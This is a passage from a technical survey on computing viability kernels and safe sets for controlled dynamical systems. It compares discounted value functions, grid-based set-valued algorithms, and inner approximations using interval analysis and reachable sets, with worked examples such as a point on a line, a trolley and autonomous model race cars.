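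Reinforcement learning often uses another discounted equation, which Jaime Fisac and others introduced in 2019. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the purpose was to make learning by repeated updates possible, because the undiscounted operator is not a contraction. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and x⁺ for the state after one step, the equation without a disturbance is

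V(x) = (1 - γ)h(x) + γ max{ h(x), min over u of V(x⁺) }.

The discounted value is a weighted average of the current h and the worst value to come. It is never larger than the undiscounted value, so the set where it is at most zero is again an outer approximation. A state from which the system fails late may have a negative value because the safe period before the failure gets most of the weight in the average.

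Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, object that this discount does not come from any score for whole trajectories. They also write that the safe set of Akametalu and colleagues may be too small or too large. Which of the two occurs depends on the level chosen, as shown above. Solanki and colleagues instead add up, over time, a discounted cost that is zero in K and negative outside it. Since the complement of K is open, even a brief exit lasts for some positive time and makes the total negative. As with Xue and colleagues, the safe states are those with value zero.

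Lee and colleagues avoid the discount. They divide a finite horizon into time slices, and at each state they average the value in the next slice with the value at a nearby state in the same slice. The weights make each step a contraction. As the step sizes go to zero, the result converges to the undiscounted V(x, T). But because the horizon is finite, even the exact V(x, T) gives only an outer approximation of the set that is safe forever.

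In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) study a different problem, in which the system must reach a target safely. They design a Lipschitz continuous value function with a contractive operator, but still certify the learned set in a separate step.

### The value function as a viability kernel

Viability theory can handle the jump without a discount by treating the value function as a set. The *epigraph* of V is the set of points on or above its graph:

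epi(V) = { (x, y) : y ≥ V(x) }.

A function is lower semicontinuous exactly when its epigraph is closed. A function with a jump can therefore still have a closed epigraph, whose boundary is vertical at the jump.

Add a coordinate y to the state, and let it stay constant, so that x' = f(x, u) and y' = 0. The constraint set is the epigraph of h. Here y acts as a limit on how large h may become. A pair (x, y) belongs to the viability kernel of epi(h) exactly when some trajectory from x satisfies h(x(t)) ≤ y for all time. By compactness, a best trajectory exists, so this is the same as V(x) ≤ y. Hence

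epi(V) = Viab(epi(h)).

Aubin proves this for nonnegative functions h, and for a larger class of values that also includes running costs. The result also holds for any h that is bounded below, because adding a constant to h adds the same constant to V.

On the line, without a cap, epi(h) is the region above a V-shaped graph. Its viability kernel is the part of that region with |x| ≤ 1/2, so the jump in V appears as vertical walls at x = ±1/2. For a finite horizon T, the walls lean outwards with slope eᵀ. As T grows, they become steeper and the epigraphs shrink to the limiting set, even though the largest error in V does not go to zero.

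The normal test from viability theory also works on the walls. Where V is smooth, (∇V, -1) is a normal to its epigraph, and the test gives H(x, ∇V) ≤ 0, which is part of the stationary equation. On the right-hand wall, at x = 1/2, V has no gradient, but (1, 0) is a normal. Its inner product with the velocity (x + u, 0) is 1/2 + u. The minimum of this over u is zero, so the wall satisfies the test.

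Hitoshi Ishii extended viscosity solutions to discontinuous functions, but his definition does not guarantee a unique solution. *Representation of Weak Solutions of Convex Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations on Infinite Horizon* (2022) replaces generalised derivatives with normals to the epigraph to obtain uniqueness for a class of infinite-horizon problems.

The epigraph also shows why discounting h makes the value function flat on the kernel. With the weight e^(-λt), the threshold y follows y' = λy instead of staying constant. If y starts positive, it eventually exceeds every value of the bounded function h. If it starts negative, it eventually falls below all of them, and the trajectory leaves the epigraph of h. If it starts at zero, it stays there, and the trajectory can remain in the epigraph exactly when the state can remain in K. Every safe state therefore has value zero, however far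 it is from the boundary.

Aubin and Frankowska (1995), in *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions*, apply the idea to infinite-horizon problems in which costs accumulate. Here y is a budget that the running cost uses up, and the value is the smallest budget that lasts forever. They compute the value in discrete time as the limit of a non-decreasing sequence of functions. They then study convergence as the time step shrinks, comparing epigraphs instead of values at each state. This second limit is in general at least as large as the true value, and equals it under a Lipschitz condition.

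Computing the whole epigraph adds a dimension to the problem. An engineer who needs only the safe set can avoid this by computing just the slice at y = 0, because y never changes in the undiscounted problem. That slice is Viab(K), and a set-valued algorithm can compute it from K without a value function.

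## How do set-valued algorithms shrink towards the kernel from outside?

Set-valued algorithms start with all of K and repeatedly delete states from which no control can keep the system in K. If every deletion is correct, the remaining set contains the kernel, so a program can stop at any time and still return an outer approximation. The difficulty is deleting enough states to make progress without deleting any safe ones.

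### Cutting balls out of K

A boundary point where the tangency test fails can't belong to the kernel. The obvious algorithm deletes all such points, takes the closure of what remains and repeats. On the line, with x' = x + u, |u| ≤ 1/2 and K = [-1, 1], it deletes 1 and -1, and the closure puts them back. Frankowska and Quincampoix point out that the algorithm returns K unchanged whenever K is the closure of its interior. It can work when K has no interior. In one of their examples, two of the four coordinates must stay at zero, and a single round of deletion gives the kernel.

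In general, they remove an open ball around each failing point x. Every trajectory from x is outside K after a short time, by a margin that they can calculate. Trajectories from points close to x stay close to those from x, so they end up outside K too. Let α be the distance between the available velocities and the contingent cone at x, M a bound on the speed in K, and ℓ the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the velocities change with the state. For convex K, the ball has radius

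(α²/(16ℓM)) e^(-α/(2M)).

Each round moves the boundary, and the next round tests the new one. Frankowska and Quincampoix prove that the sets shrink to exactly the kernel.

Set-valued algorithms can shrink towards the kernel very slowly. On the line, M = 1.5, ℓ = 1 and α = 0.5 at the right-hand edge, so the first round moves the edge from 1 to about 0.991. The algorithm needs about 200 rounds to reach 0.6.

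In the game version of 1994, Cardaliaguet and colleagues use a much larger ball. Let n be a proximal normal of length 1 at x, and suppose that the normal test fails by

α = max over d of min over u of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ > 0.

The algorithms cut away an open ball of radius α/(M + ℓ) around x. On the line without a disturbance, the radius at an edge a is (a - 0.5)/2.5. Each round therefore removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, moving the edge from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.68 and 0.608.

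This radius is safe in one dimension, but it can be too large in higher dimensions. Take the trolley between two walls, with p' = v, v' = u and |u| ≤ 1, and cap p' so that |p'| ≤ 2 to bound the speed. The cap doesn't change the kernel, and it gives M = √5 and ℓ = 1. At the right-hand wall with v = 0.1, the test fails by α = 0.1, so the algorithm removes a ball of radius 0.031. This deletes the state p = 0.995, v = 0.1, which is only 0.005 away and is safe because the trolley can brake from there to a halt exactly at the wall.

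The error is in a lemma about the distance from x to the kernel. The proof shows that the kernel point nearest to x + n is at least α/(M + ℓ) away from x, but another kernel point may be closer to x, as it is here. The rest of the convergence proof still shows that the limit is a discriminating domain, so the limit lies inside the kernel. However, it may be smaller than the kernel, and the sets along the way are not guaranteed to contain the kernel. Because the trolley needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, no radius proportional to α can be right for every system. The smaller radius of Frankowska and Quincampoix is proportional to α² for small α, and it keeps this safe state.

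Their paper also has a version for convex problems. Let a point in the plane move by x' = x + u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1, and let K be the square with corners (±1, ±1). The tangency test fails only at the four corners, because everywhere else on the boundary the control can make the point slide along the edge, but the kernel is the disc of radius 1. The convex version cuts a ball out at each failing corner and then takes the convex hull of what remains, which turns the square into a polygon with more corners. A program can store such polygons exactly and only has to test their corners.

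### Moving in short time steps

Patrick Saint-Pierre's 1994 algorithm replaces continuous time with steps of length τ and deletes every state that has no successor in the current set. It does not need normals or a description of the boundary.

An algorithm that uses the Euler step x + τf(x, u) as the successor of x under the control u can delete safe states. For example, if a mass on a spring follows p' = v and v' = -p, its trajectories (p, v) are circles around the origin, so every state in the disc K = {p² + v² ≤ 1} is safe. But an Euler step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + τ²), so the algorithm deletes each state other than the origin after enough rounds.

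Saint-Pierre's remedy is *dilation*, the enlargement of the successor set by a ball that covers the error. In a time s the state moves at most Ms, so the available velocities change by at most Mℓs. Adding up these changes from 0 to τ gives Mℓτ²/2. If the velocities available at each state form a convex set F(x), their average over the step also lies within the corresponding distance of F(x). The dilated successor set is therefore

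G(x) = { all points within Mℓτ²/2 of x + τF(x) }.

The enlarged Euler step contains the true state after time τ for every trajectory that stays in K. For the spring, M and ℓ are both 1, and a ball of radius τ²/2 is just large enough to bring the Euler step back into the disc.

The algorithm works as follows, in the version for games:

```
r ← Mℓτ²/2
C ← K
repeat
    B ← the states x in C for which some disturbance d
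        leaves no control u such that
        C has a point within r of x + τ f(x, u, d)
    C ← C without B
until B is empty
return C
```

Without a disturbance, B contains the states from which no control leads back to C. In a game, the control may respond to the disturbance d, so the algorithm approximates the discriminating kernel. On a continuous state space the loop may never end, but every set C it produces is an outer approximation of the kernel.

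For the line with τ = 0.1, the dilation is 0.0075. From a state x to the right of 0.5, the leftmost successor is

x + 0.1(x - 0.5) - 0.0075 = 1.1x - 0.0575.

The algorithm keeps x if this is no larger than the current edge. The edge moves from 1 to 0.961, then to 0.926, and settles at 0.575. At that point the best control leaves an outward drift of 0.075, which in one step moves the state by exactly the size of the dilation, so the algorithm wrongly keeps the states between 0.5 and 0.575. With τ = 0.01 the edge settles at 0.5075, but takes about ten times as many rounds to get close to that value.

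With a disturbance |d| ≤ 0.2, the bound on speed rises to 1.7 and the dilation to 0.0085. The computed edge then settles at 0.385, while the edge of the discriminating kernel is at 0.3.

### What the outer-inclusion theorem guarantees

Under the same boundedness, Lipschitz and convexity assumptions as for their normal test, Cardaliaguet and colleagues prove two things about this discretisation.

- For every τ > 0, the discrete kernel contains the true discriminating kernel.
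- As τ goes to 0, the discrete kernels converge to the true one.

The viability kernel is the special case without a disturbance.

The inclusion follows from the dilation. For any state in the true kernel and any constant d, some trajectory from that state stays in the kernel. Its position after time τ is therefore in the kernel, and it also belongs to the dilated successor set, so no round can delete a state of the kernel.

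To prove convergence, suppose that states in the discrete kernels approach a limit x as τ goes to 0. Joining the successive states of each discrete trajectory with straight lines gives polygonal paths like those in the proof of the viability theorem. Some sequence of these paths converges to a true trajectory from x that stays in the limit of the discrete kernels. If K is bounded and the true kernel is empty, the discrete kernel is also empty once τ is small enough.

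The same reasoning limits how long the system can stay in K from a deleted state. A trajectory that stays in K until time nτ provides n successors in K, so its starting state survives n rounds. Therefore, if the version of the algorithm without a disturbance deletes a state in round n, the system starting from that state leaves K by time nτ under every control.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The error is 0.75τ on the line, but it can be much larger for other systems. Let x' = xᵐ/m on K = [-1, 1], with m odd and no control. For every m, the viability kernel is {0}, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the speed never exceeds 1/m, yet the algorithm settles at the interval with endpoints ±(τ/2)^(1/m). For τ = 0.1, the right-hand endpoint is 0.05 if m = 1, 0.37 if m = 3 and 0.72 if m = 9. The more slowly the system moves states away from the kernel, the more of them the dilation can keep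 in the computed set. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* refers to a published error bound for the dilated algorithm, but the example shows that no useful bound can depend on τ, M and ℓ alone.

A large ℓ also makes the dilation large, which becomes a problem when the law of motion includes a neural network. Some systems, such as x' = √|x| near zero, have no finite ℓ. *An Algorithm for Viability Kernels in Hoelderian Case* (Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1993) extends the method and its convergence proofs to such systems.

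### Adding a grid

A computer can't store an arbitrary set of states, so it stores a finite set of grid points. Let ρ be the largest distance between any state and its nearest grid point. In one dimension, ρ is half the grid spacing.

The grid introduces two further errors. A state in the kernel may fall between grid points, and so may its successor. Cardaliaguet and colleagues cover both with a larger dilation,

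r = (2 + τℓ)ρ + Mℓτ²/2,

and start from all grid points within ρ of K instead of only those in K. They prove that the algorithm then keeps every grid point within ρ of the discrete kernel. Since every state is within ρ of some grid point, balls of radius ρ around the surviving points cover the whole kernel.

The dilation for the grid applies at every step, so shorter steps cause it more often in the same period. Dividing r by τ shows the effect on the velocity:

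2ρ/τ + ℓρ + Mℓτ/2.

If τ goes to 0 while ρ stays fixed, the term 2ρ/τ grows without limit. The grid spacing must therefore shrink faster than the time step. In their convergence proof, Cardaliaguet and colleagues let ρ shrink at least as fast as τ².

The table shows the right-hand edge of the covered region on the line, where the true value is 0.5.

| Grid spacing | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.04 | τ = 0.01 |
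|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.73 | 0.91 | All of K |
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.0001 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

With a spacing of 0.015, reducing τ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the result useless because the algorithm deletes nothing. Even at the edge of K, the point drifts outwards by only 0.005 per step under the best control. This is less than the dilation of 0.015, so every state has a successor in K. ρ exceeds Mℓτ²/2 only for the entries 0.91, "All of K" and 0.61.

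If ρ shrinks in proportion to τ², halving the error on the line requires a grid four times as fine. For a system with n state variables that behaves the same way, halving the error requires 4ⁿ times as many grid points, or 256 times as many for n = 4.

### Why a grid kernel can err on both sides

The outer-inclusion theorem has conditions that programs often don't meet, so a grid kernel may omit safe states as well as include unsafe ones, as stated earlier.

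One reason is a smaller dilation. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) describes Saint-Pierre's algorithm with a ball whose radius is the grid resolution plus Mℓτ²/2, and states that the approximation is from outside. If ρ measures the resolution, this ball always contains a grid point, but that point may lie outside K even when the true successor is inside.

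For the spring, suppose a program uses the radius ρ + Mℓτ²/2, starts from the grid points in the unit disc, and has a grid spacing of 0.1 and a time step of 0.25. In two dimensions ρ is about 0.071, so the radius is about 0.102. The Euler step from (1, 0) leads to (1, -0.25). The nearest grid points, (1, -0.2) and (1, -0.3), are outside the disc. The nearest ones inside it, (0.9, -0.2) and (0.9, -0.3), are 0.112 away, which is more than the radius. The program therefore deletes (1, 0) in the first round, although the mass can swing from there forever without leaving K. With the larger dilation and the larger starting set, it would keep this state.

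Testing only some of the controls can also remove safe states. If a program for the line tries only u = -0.4, 0 and 0.4 with τ = 0.1, the edge settles at 0.475, which is 0.025 inside the kernel. Testing only some of the disturbances preserves outer inclusion, because testing fewer disturbances can only leave more states in the set. Cardaliaguet and colleagues show that the algorithm still converges if each round tests a finer sample of disturbances.

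*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, by Alexander Liniger and John Lygeros, describes the grid kernel as an inner approximation of the dilated system's kernel. The dilated system has more successors than the real one, so its kernel may be larger than the real kernel, and lying inside it does not prove that a state is safe for the real system. The paper also notes that even a controller that obeys the grid kernel is not guaranteed to stay in it when the state lies between grid points.

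The capture-basin version of the algorithm starts from the target and repeatedly adds states that have a successor in the current set. Kittel and colleagues call this an approximation from the interior because the sets grow from inside, but with dilated successors they can grow beyond the capture basin. For example, suppose the target on the line is [-0.1, 0.1], and the control can reach it from every state strictly between -0.5 and 0.5. With τ = 0.1 and no grid, the algorithm adds every state strictly between -0.575 and 0.575, including 0.55, from which no control can reach the target.

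The algorithm checks states only at multiples of the time step τ, so it can also miss a path that leaves K and returns between two checks. Liniger and Lygeros plan in steps of 0.16 seconds for model cars on a track 37 centimetres wide. At 2 metres per second, a car covers 32 centimetres in one step. They therefore use a modified algorithm that also rejects controls whose path leaves the track between checks.

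### What the computation costs

A grid with N points along each axis has Nⁿ points in n dimensions. With N = 100, that is ten thousand points for two state variables, a hundred million for four and a trillion for six. Storing one bit per point takes 125 gigabytes in six dimensions. The number of successors also grows with the dimension. If ρ equals Mℓτ²/2 and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, each dilation ball contains at least 3ⁿ grid points, which is 729 for n = 6.

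The racing kernel shows what is feasible in four dimensions. Its state consists of two position coordinates, the heading and one of 129 driving modes, each with constant velocities. The model already works in discrete time, so only the grid requires a dilation. On a quad-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, Liniger and Lygeros needed the following times:

| Distance between grid points | Grid points | Viability kernel | Discriminating kernel |
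|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 65.5 million | 5 hours | 44 hours |
| 3 cm | 157 million | 12 hours | 110 hours |

Computing the discriminating kernel takes about nine times as long because the algorithm must also go through the disturbances. Here the disturbances represent grid error in a method for computing an inner approximation.

The kernel is computed once, before the car drives. In simulation, restricting the planner to the viability kernel cut its median computing time per decision from 44 milliseconds to less than one, because it could discard most candidate paths early. The mean lap time was 8.39 seconds with the finer kernel, 8.57 with the coarser one and 8.77 without a kernel. The car was off the track in 3 of 10,000 time steps with the finer kernel, in none with the coarser one and in 10 without a kernel. The simulation used a more detailed car model than the kernel computation did,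 so these figures don't measure the grid error alone. The share of grid points in K that belonged to the viability kernel was about 35% on every grid Liniger and Lygeros tried, which is reassuring but doesn't bound the error.

An unbounded K needs preparation, since it would require infinitely many grid points. Kittel and colleagues faced this problem in a model of climate and the economy whose state consists of excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. They replaced each variable x by x/(c + x), where c is its present value, so that the range from zero to infinity fits between 0 and 1. This made speeds differ by orders of magnitude across the grid, so they also replaced the velocity f by

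f/(‖f‖ + ε), with a small ε > 0.

The system then follows the same paths at a speed close to 1 almost everywhere. The kernel depends only on these paths, so it doesn't change. But near an equilibrium the new velocity is about f/ε, so a small ε makes the Lipschitz constant large and increases the dilation that the theorem requires.

The constraints allowed at most 345 gigatonnes of carbon above the pre-industrial level and required an annual output of at least 40 trillion dollars. The algorithm found a region where society can respect both limits forever only by repeatedly restraining growth. In that region, the model's carbon tax and subsidies are too weak to make renewable energy competitive.

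Several programs compute or store viability kernels. PyViability is a small Python library from the climate project, still very preliminary according to its documentation. VIKAASA runs in MATLAB and GNU Octave. ViabLab can store a kernel as bars, which are segments along one axis of the grid, instead of listing every point. One four-dimensional kernel takes 17,430 bars.

*Viabilitree*, a framework by Alvarez, Reuillon and de Aldama, stores the kernel as a kd-tree, which divides the state space into boxes by splitting it along one axis at a time. The program chooses which states to test and refines the boxes that appear to contain the boundary, so it doesn't need a fine grid far from the boundary. Its developers prove that the algorithm converges and compare its results with kernels that have exact formulas. Convergence alone doesn't show whether a given tree errs inside or outside the kernel.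 Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016) instead use interval analysis, which calculates with ranges of numbers, to enclose the kernel between an inner and an outer approximation.

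## How is a safe set computed that lies inside the kernel?

On the line, Saint-Pierre's algorithm with τ = 0.1 converges to [-0.575, 0.575]. Because this interval is an outer approximation, it proves that no control can save the point at 0.6, but it can't certify any state as safe. Researchers have found four ways to compute a set that lies inside the kernel. They differ in how many state variables they can handle and whether the guarantee covers all time or only a finite horizon.

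### Letting an opponent choose the error

Saint-Pierre's algorithm keeps a state x if, for some control u, the ball around the Euler step x + τf(x, u) contains at least one point of the current set C. This assumes the most favourable discretisation error. To compute an inner approximation, the algorithm must instead assume that an opponent chooses the error, and keep x only if some control u puts the whole ball inside C. The true state after time τ lies in that ball, and therefore in C.

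On the line with τ = 0.1, the ball has radius 0.0075. Under the best control, u = -1/2, its rightmost point is

x + 0.1(x - 0.5) + 0.0075 = 1.1x - 0.0425.

This is no larger than x only if x ≤ 0.425, so the algorithm settles at [-0.425, 0.425]. The computed inner and outer edges, 0.425 and 0.575, bracket the true edge at 0.5. With τ = 0.01 they are 0.4925 and 0.5075. If a disturbance |d| ≤ 0.2 also acts on the point, the inner edge for τ = 0.1 is 0.215, the outer edge is 0.385 and the true edge is 0.3.

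Unlike the outer algorithm, this one must run until it deletes nothing more. After ten rounds the edge is still at about 0.647, and a program that stopped there would classify lost states as safe. The state must also stay in K between steps. It moves at most Mτ in one step, where M is the bound on speed, so it is enough to start the algorithm from the states at least Mτ from the edge of K.

Each grid point represents a cell, the box of states around it, and the opponent also chooses where in the cell the state lies. This choice shifts the successor by at most Lρ in each coordinate, where ρ is half the grid spacing and L is the Lipschitz constant of the one-step motion. The algorithm keeps a grid point only if some control leads into the cells of remaining grid points for every such shift. With a spacing of 0.015 and τ = 0.1, the remaining cells on the line end at 0.4125, compared with 0.73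 for the outer algorithm on the same grid.

However, a coarse grid can cause the algorithm to delete every cell. For the trolley between two walls, this happens when the cells are taller than τ in the speed direction. Full braking for one step lowers the speed by only τ, so a trolley in the top right-hand corner of the fastest surviving cells rolls out of them to the right before it can drop into a slower row. (If those cells are too slow for this, the mirror image happens at the other end.) The algorithm keeps deleting such cells until none are left. With τ = 0.01, the grid spacing for the speed must be 0.01 or less for any state to survive.

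### The racing cars

*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, by Liniger and Lygeros, applies this idea to the four-dimensional racing kernel. They cover the grid error by adding a disturbance v, with every component between -Lρ and Lρ, to their discrete-time planning model, and then compute the discriminating kernel.

A program can test only finitely many values of the disturbance v. This is harmless for an outer approximation but unsound for an inner one, since an untested v between two tested ones may lead out of the set. Liniger and Lygeros therefore modify the algorithm. For each tested v and each control, it computes the box of all disturbances that lead to the same grid point as v. It keeps a state only if the boxes that lead to grid points in the set cover the whole range of v. Checking this exactly is a combinatorial problem, so the algorithm uses only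 the largest such box for each tested v and checks that neighbouring boxes overlap. If all neighbours overlap, including diagonal ones, the boxes leave no gap. The method requires a square grid and a finite set of controls.

The paper claims that from any state in the cell of a surviving grid point, some control leads into the cell of another surviving grid point. This guarantee would matter in practice because a real car is almost never exactly on a grid point. But the proof has a gap because it lets the control depend on v, although v itself depends on the control.

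For example, let K be the union of [-1, 1] and [9, 11], and let ρ = 0.1. From a state x in [9, 11], the control can choose x - 9 or 9 - x as the next state, and from [-1, 1] the next state is always 0. The possible successors of 10 are 1 and -1. The control picks -1 if v shifts the successor to the right and 1 if v shifts it to the left, so 10 belongs to the discriminating kernel. Yet the cell of 10 contains 10.1, whose successors 1.1 and -1.1 are both outside K. Moving from 10 to 10.1 shifts the successor to the right under one choice of control and to the left under the other, so no single v describes the shift.

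The leadership kernel avoids this, because the control must be chosen before v is known. In the example it ends at 9.9, and every state in the cell around 9.9 is safe. Liniger and Lygeros note that this variant gives the inner guarantee without the modified algorithm. The difference matters for their cars, because an error in the heading displaces a fast car further than a slow one. With either kernel, a cell at the edge of the track can also extend past it by ρ, so K should be shrunk by that amount beforehand.

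The discriminating kernel was smaller than the viability kernel on every grid, as it should be, and approached it as the grid became finer. On the track, the two kernels led to similar results:

| Test | Viability kernel: lap time | Times off limits | Discriminating kernel: lap time | Times off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 4 cm grid | 8.57 s | 0 | 8.60 s | 1 |
| Simulation, 3 cm grid | 8.39 s | 3 | 8.41 s | 6 |
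| Real cars, 4 cm grid | 8.86 s | 42 | 8.94 s | 46 |

Lap times are means for the simulations and medians for the real cars. Each test lasted 200 seconds, and the counts show how many time steps the car spent breaking the track limits. For the real cars, Liniger and Lygeros moved the track edge inwards by 1.5 centimetres when computing the kernels, and counted a violation whenever a car came within half a centimetre of the true edge. When a car left the kernel, the planner treated the car as if it were in the nearest viable neighbouring cell. If there was none, the car made an emergency stop.

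With the discriminating kernel, the cars braked earlier before corners and left them faster, but they did not violate the limits less often. Liniger and Lygeros still conclude that this kernel leads to a safer driving style. The guarantee covers only the grid error in the planning model, which lets a car change speed instantly. Liniger and Lygeros attribute the real cars' many violations mainly to the mismatch between model and car, which neither kernel takes into account.

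The discriminating kernel is more conservative, which also hurt performance in a simulation with obstacles on the track. In one arrangement, the discriminating kernel was empty, while the planner with the ordinary viability kernel drove round the obstacles. In an easier arrangement, both planners succeeded, with mean lap times of 9.27 seconds for the discriminating kernel and 9.07 seconds for the viability kernel.

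### Over-approximating the unsafe states

An engineer can also apply the outer method unchanged to the unsafe states and approve only the states outside the computed set. An error that makes the computed set too large then excludes safe states from approval instead of admitting lost ones.

*Guaranteed Overapproximations of Unsafe Sets for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, by Alexandre Bayen, Eva Crück and Claire Tomlin (2002), used viability techniques to over-approximate the set of states from which the system becomes unsafe within a finite time. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that viability schemes could guarantee on which side of the true boundary the error fell, which numerical Hamilton-Jacobi methods could not yet do. However, the boundary that viability schemes computed was no more accurate than the grid spacing.

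Crück describes the time to reach a target with a viability kernel by adding a clock variable s, which decreases at rate 1, and considering pairs (x, s). In this construction, the target is the region outside K, and a pair is unsafe if no control can keep the state in K for s units of time. The algorithm starts by treating every pair with s ≥ 0 as unsafe. It deletes a pair only when some control can keep the state in K until s reaches 0, whatever the discretisation error. To cover exits between two steps, it also treats every state within Mτ of the edge of K as having left K. The program can stop at any time, because the pairs it hasn't deleted still count as unsafe.

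On the line with τ = 0.01 and a horizon of 3, this procedure approves the states up to about 0.517. This is correct, because the control can keep the point in K for three units of time from any state up to 0.525. But 0.517 lies outside the viability kernel, and a point starting there leaves K after about 3.4 units of time. An over-approximation of the states that fail by time T guarantees safety only until T. As the horizon grows, the approved set shrinks to the inner set obtained by letting the opponent choose the error, which ends at 0.4925 for this τ.

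The method applies to nonlinear systems with disturbances, but it needs a grid. In 2008, Crück put the practical limit of grid methods at three or four state variables, or five on a coarse grid.

Crück also proposed a way to save effort when f(x, u, d) = f₀(x) + f₁(x)u + f₂(x)d and both inputs may be zero. A state belongs to the discriminating kernel if the system starting there stays in K under every disturbance with the control set to zero. The invariance kernel of the uncontrolled system is therefore an inner bound, and the viability kernel of the undisturbed system is an outer one. For x' = -x + u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.2 and K = [-1, 1], the inner bound is all of K. For the point on the line it is empty, because that system needs active control to stay in K. The dilated grid algorithm that Crück uses overestimates the invariance kernel, so its output may not lie inside the discriminating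 kernel.

*Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) presents a method for discrete-time nonlinear systems that computes upper and lower bounds on the value function. Both bounds account for the grid error, and one also corrects for stopping the iteration early. The method then splits only the cells that the bounds cannot yet classify as safe or unsafe, which tightens its over-approximation of the unsafe set.

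### Growing the set from a seed

The methods described so far compute inner sets by deleting states, and these sets are guaranteed safe for all time only once the deletions have stopped. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin (2016), in *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel*, instead start from a small set in which the control can certainly keep the system, and enlarge it. The control can therefore keep the system safe for all time from any state in any intermediate set.

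Their starting sets are sublevel sets of a smooth function g. Suppose that the set where g(x) ≤ 0 is a closed and bounded subset of K, and that

min over u of ⟨∇g(x), f(x, u)⟩ < 0 wherever g(x) = 0.

This is the normal test for viability with a strict inequality, so the control can keep the state in the set forever. On the line, g(x) = x² - 0.16 gives the seed [-0.4, 0.4], since at x = 0.4 the control u = -1/2 produces a velocity of -0.1.

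Any state from which the control can reach the seed without leaving K also belongs to the kernel, because the control can keep the state in K after it arrives. Monnet and colleagues find such states with interval analysis, which can enclose all the trajectories that start in a box of states. An interval program rounds the lower end of every range down and the upper end up, so rounding errors can't invalidate the result.

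The algorithm divides the rest of K into boxes and fixes a time t. It treats each box as follows:

- It picks a control at random and encloses the trajectories from the box until time t. If the enclosure stays in K and ends inside the inner set, the box joins the inner set.
- Otherwise it encloses the states that any control can produce at time t. If they all lie outside K or in rejected boxes, it rejects the box.
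- If neither test succeeds, it splits the box and tries the parts in the next round.

On the line, u = -1/2 moves the point from 0.45 to the seed in about 0.7 units of time. The inner set grows towards 0.5 from below, while the rejected boxes approach 0.5 from above. A box with 0.5 in its interior contains both safe and lost states, so it stays undecided however finely the program splits the boxes. The inner set and the undecided boxes together form an outer approximation of the kernel.

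Monnet and colleagues tested the method on a car that drives over hills between two cliffs. The state is the car's position, between 0 and 12, and its speed, between -6 and 6. The motor can change the acceleration by at most 2 in either direction, which is not always enough to overcome gravity. To find seeds, they linearized the system near several equilibria, at the tops and bottoms of the hills, and built a quadratic function g for each. This took 10 seconds on a laptop. Enlarging the seeds with a precision of 0.1 in both variables took another hour and 23 minutes and left a band of undecided boxes.

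That is a long time for two state variables. The algorithm splits only the boxes it can't classify, but the number of boxes along the boundary still grows exponentially with the dimension. In theory the method extends to any number of variables, though the published software handles only two.

The method also depends on finding a seed. For a mass on a spring with p' = v and v' = -p, every state in the unit disc is safe, yet no seed exists, because the motion preserves area and so can't carry a region of positive area strictly into its own interior. A race car not allowed to stop has no equilibrium, so its seeds would have to come from somewhere else, such as a lap it can repeat.

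### Working with whole sets

Grids and boxes limit all of these methods to a few state variables. For linear systems, other methods compute with whole sets, such as ellipsoids, whose descriptions grow only moderately with the number of state variables. Engineers had long used these methods for reachability, and *Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets* (Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues, 2012) showed how to obtain viability kernels with them.

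Let Reach(S) be the *maximal reachable set* of S, which contains the states that some control can bring into S after one time step. The recursion is

K₀ = K, Kₙ₊₁ = K ∩ Reach(Kₙ).

In discrete time, Kₙ is exactly the set of states from which the control can keep the system in K for n steps. Computing these sets follows the same idea as Saint-Pierre's algorithm, but without testing individual states. Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues (2013) point out in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems* that when a program has to approximate the sets, intersecting with K works better than intersecting with Kₙ, because K is exact and usually has a simpler shape.

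For a system in continuous time, Kaynama and colleagues first shrink K by Mτ so that trajectories cannot leave K between steps. They prove that Kₙ then lies inside the finite-horizon kernel for time nτ. As τ approaches zero, the computed sets fill the finite-horizon kernel, except perhaps for states from which the system can stay in K only by touching its boundary.

As with the clock method, the guarantee is only for a finite horizon. On the line with τ = 0.1, the recursion starts from [-0.85, 0.85], and the right-hand edge after n steps is

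0.5 + 0.35e^(-nτ).

For a horizon of 3, this is 0.517, which is inside the finite-horizon kernel but outside the viability kernel. Both papers call the finite-horizon set "the viability kernel", so a reader could mistake their results for a guarantee that holds for all time.

The recursion gives such a guarantee if it reaches a set Kₙ that lies inside Kₙ₊₁, by the same argument as for two equal finite-horizon kernels. In one discrete-time example, a version of the trolley with limits on both position and speed, the sets stopped changing within 16 steps, but on the line they never stop changing.

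Starting from a seed also solves this problem here. If K₀ is [-0.4, 0.4] instead of the shrunken K, the same recursion gives the edge 0.5 - 0.1e^(-nτ), which is about 0.495 after three units of time. Each of these sets is sound for all time.

### Ellipsoids and support vectors

Computing Reach(S) is easy for a linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the next state. If A is invertible,

Reach(S) = { A⁻¹(y - Bu) : y in S, u permitted }.

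If S, K and the set of permitted controls are convex, so is every Kₙ. The remaining task is to choose a shape that a computer can store.

**Polytopes**, the higher-dimensional counterparts of polygons, represent every step exactly if K and the set of permitted controls are also polytopes. However, the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and Maidens and colleagues found the method infeasible beyond four dimensions.

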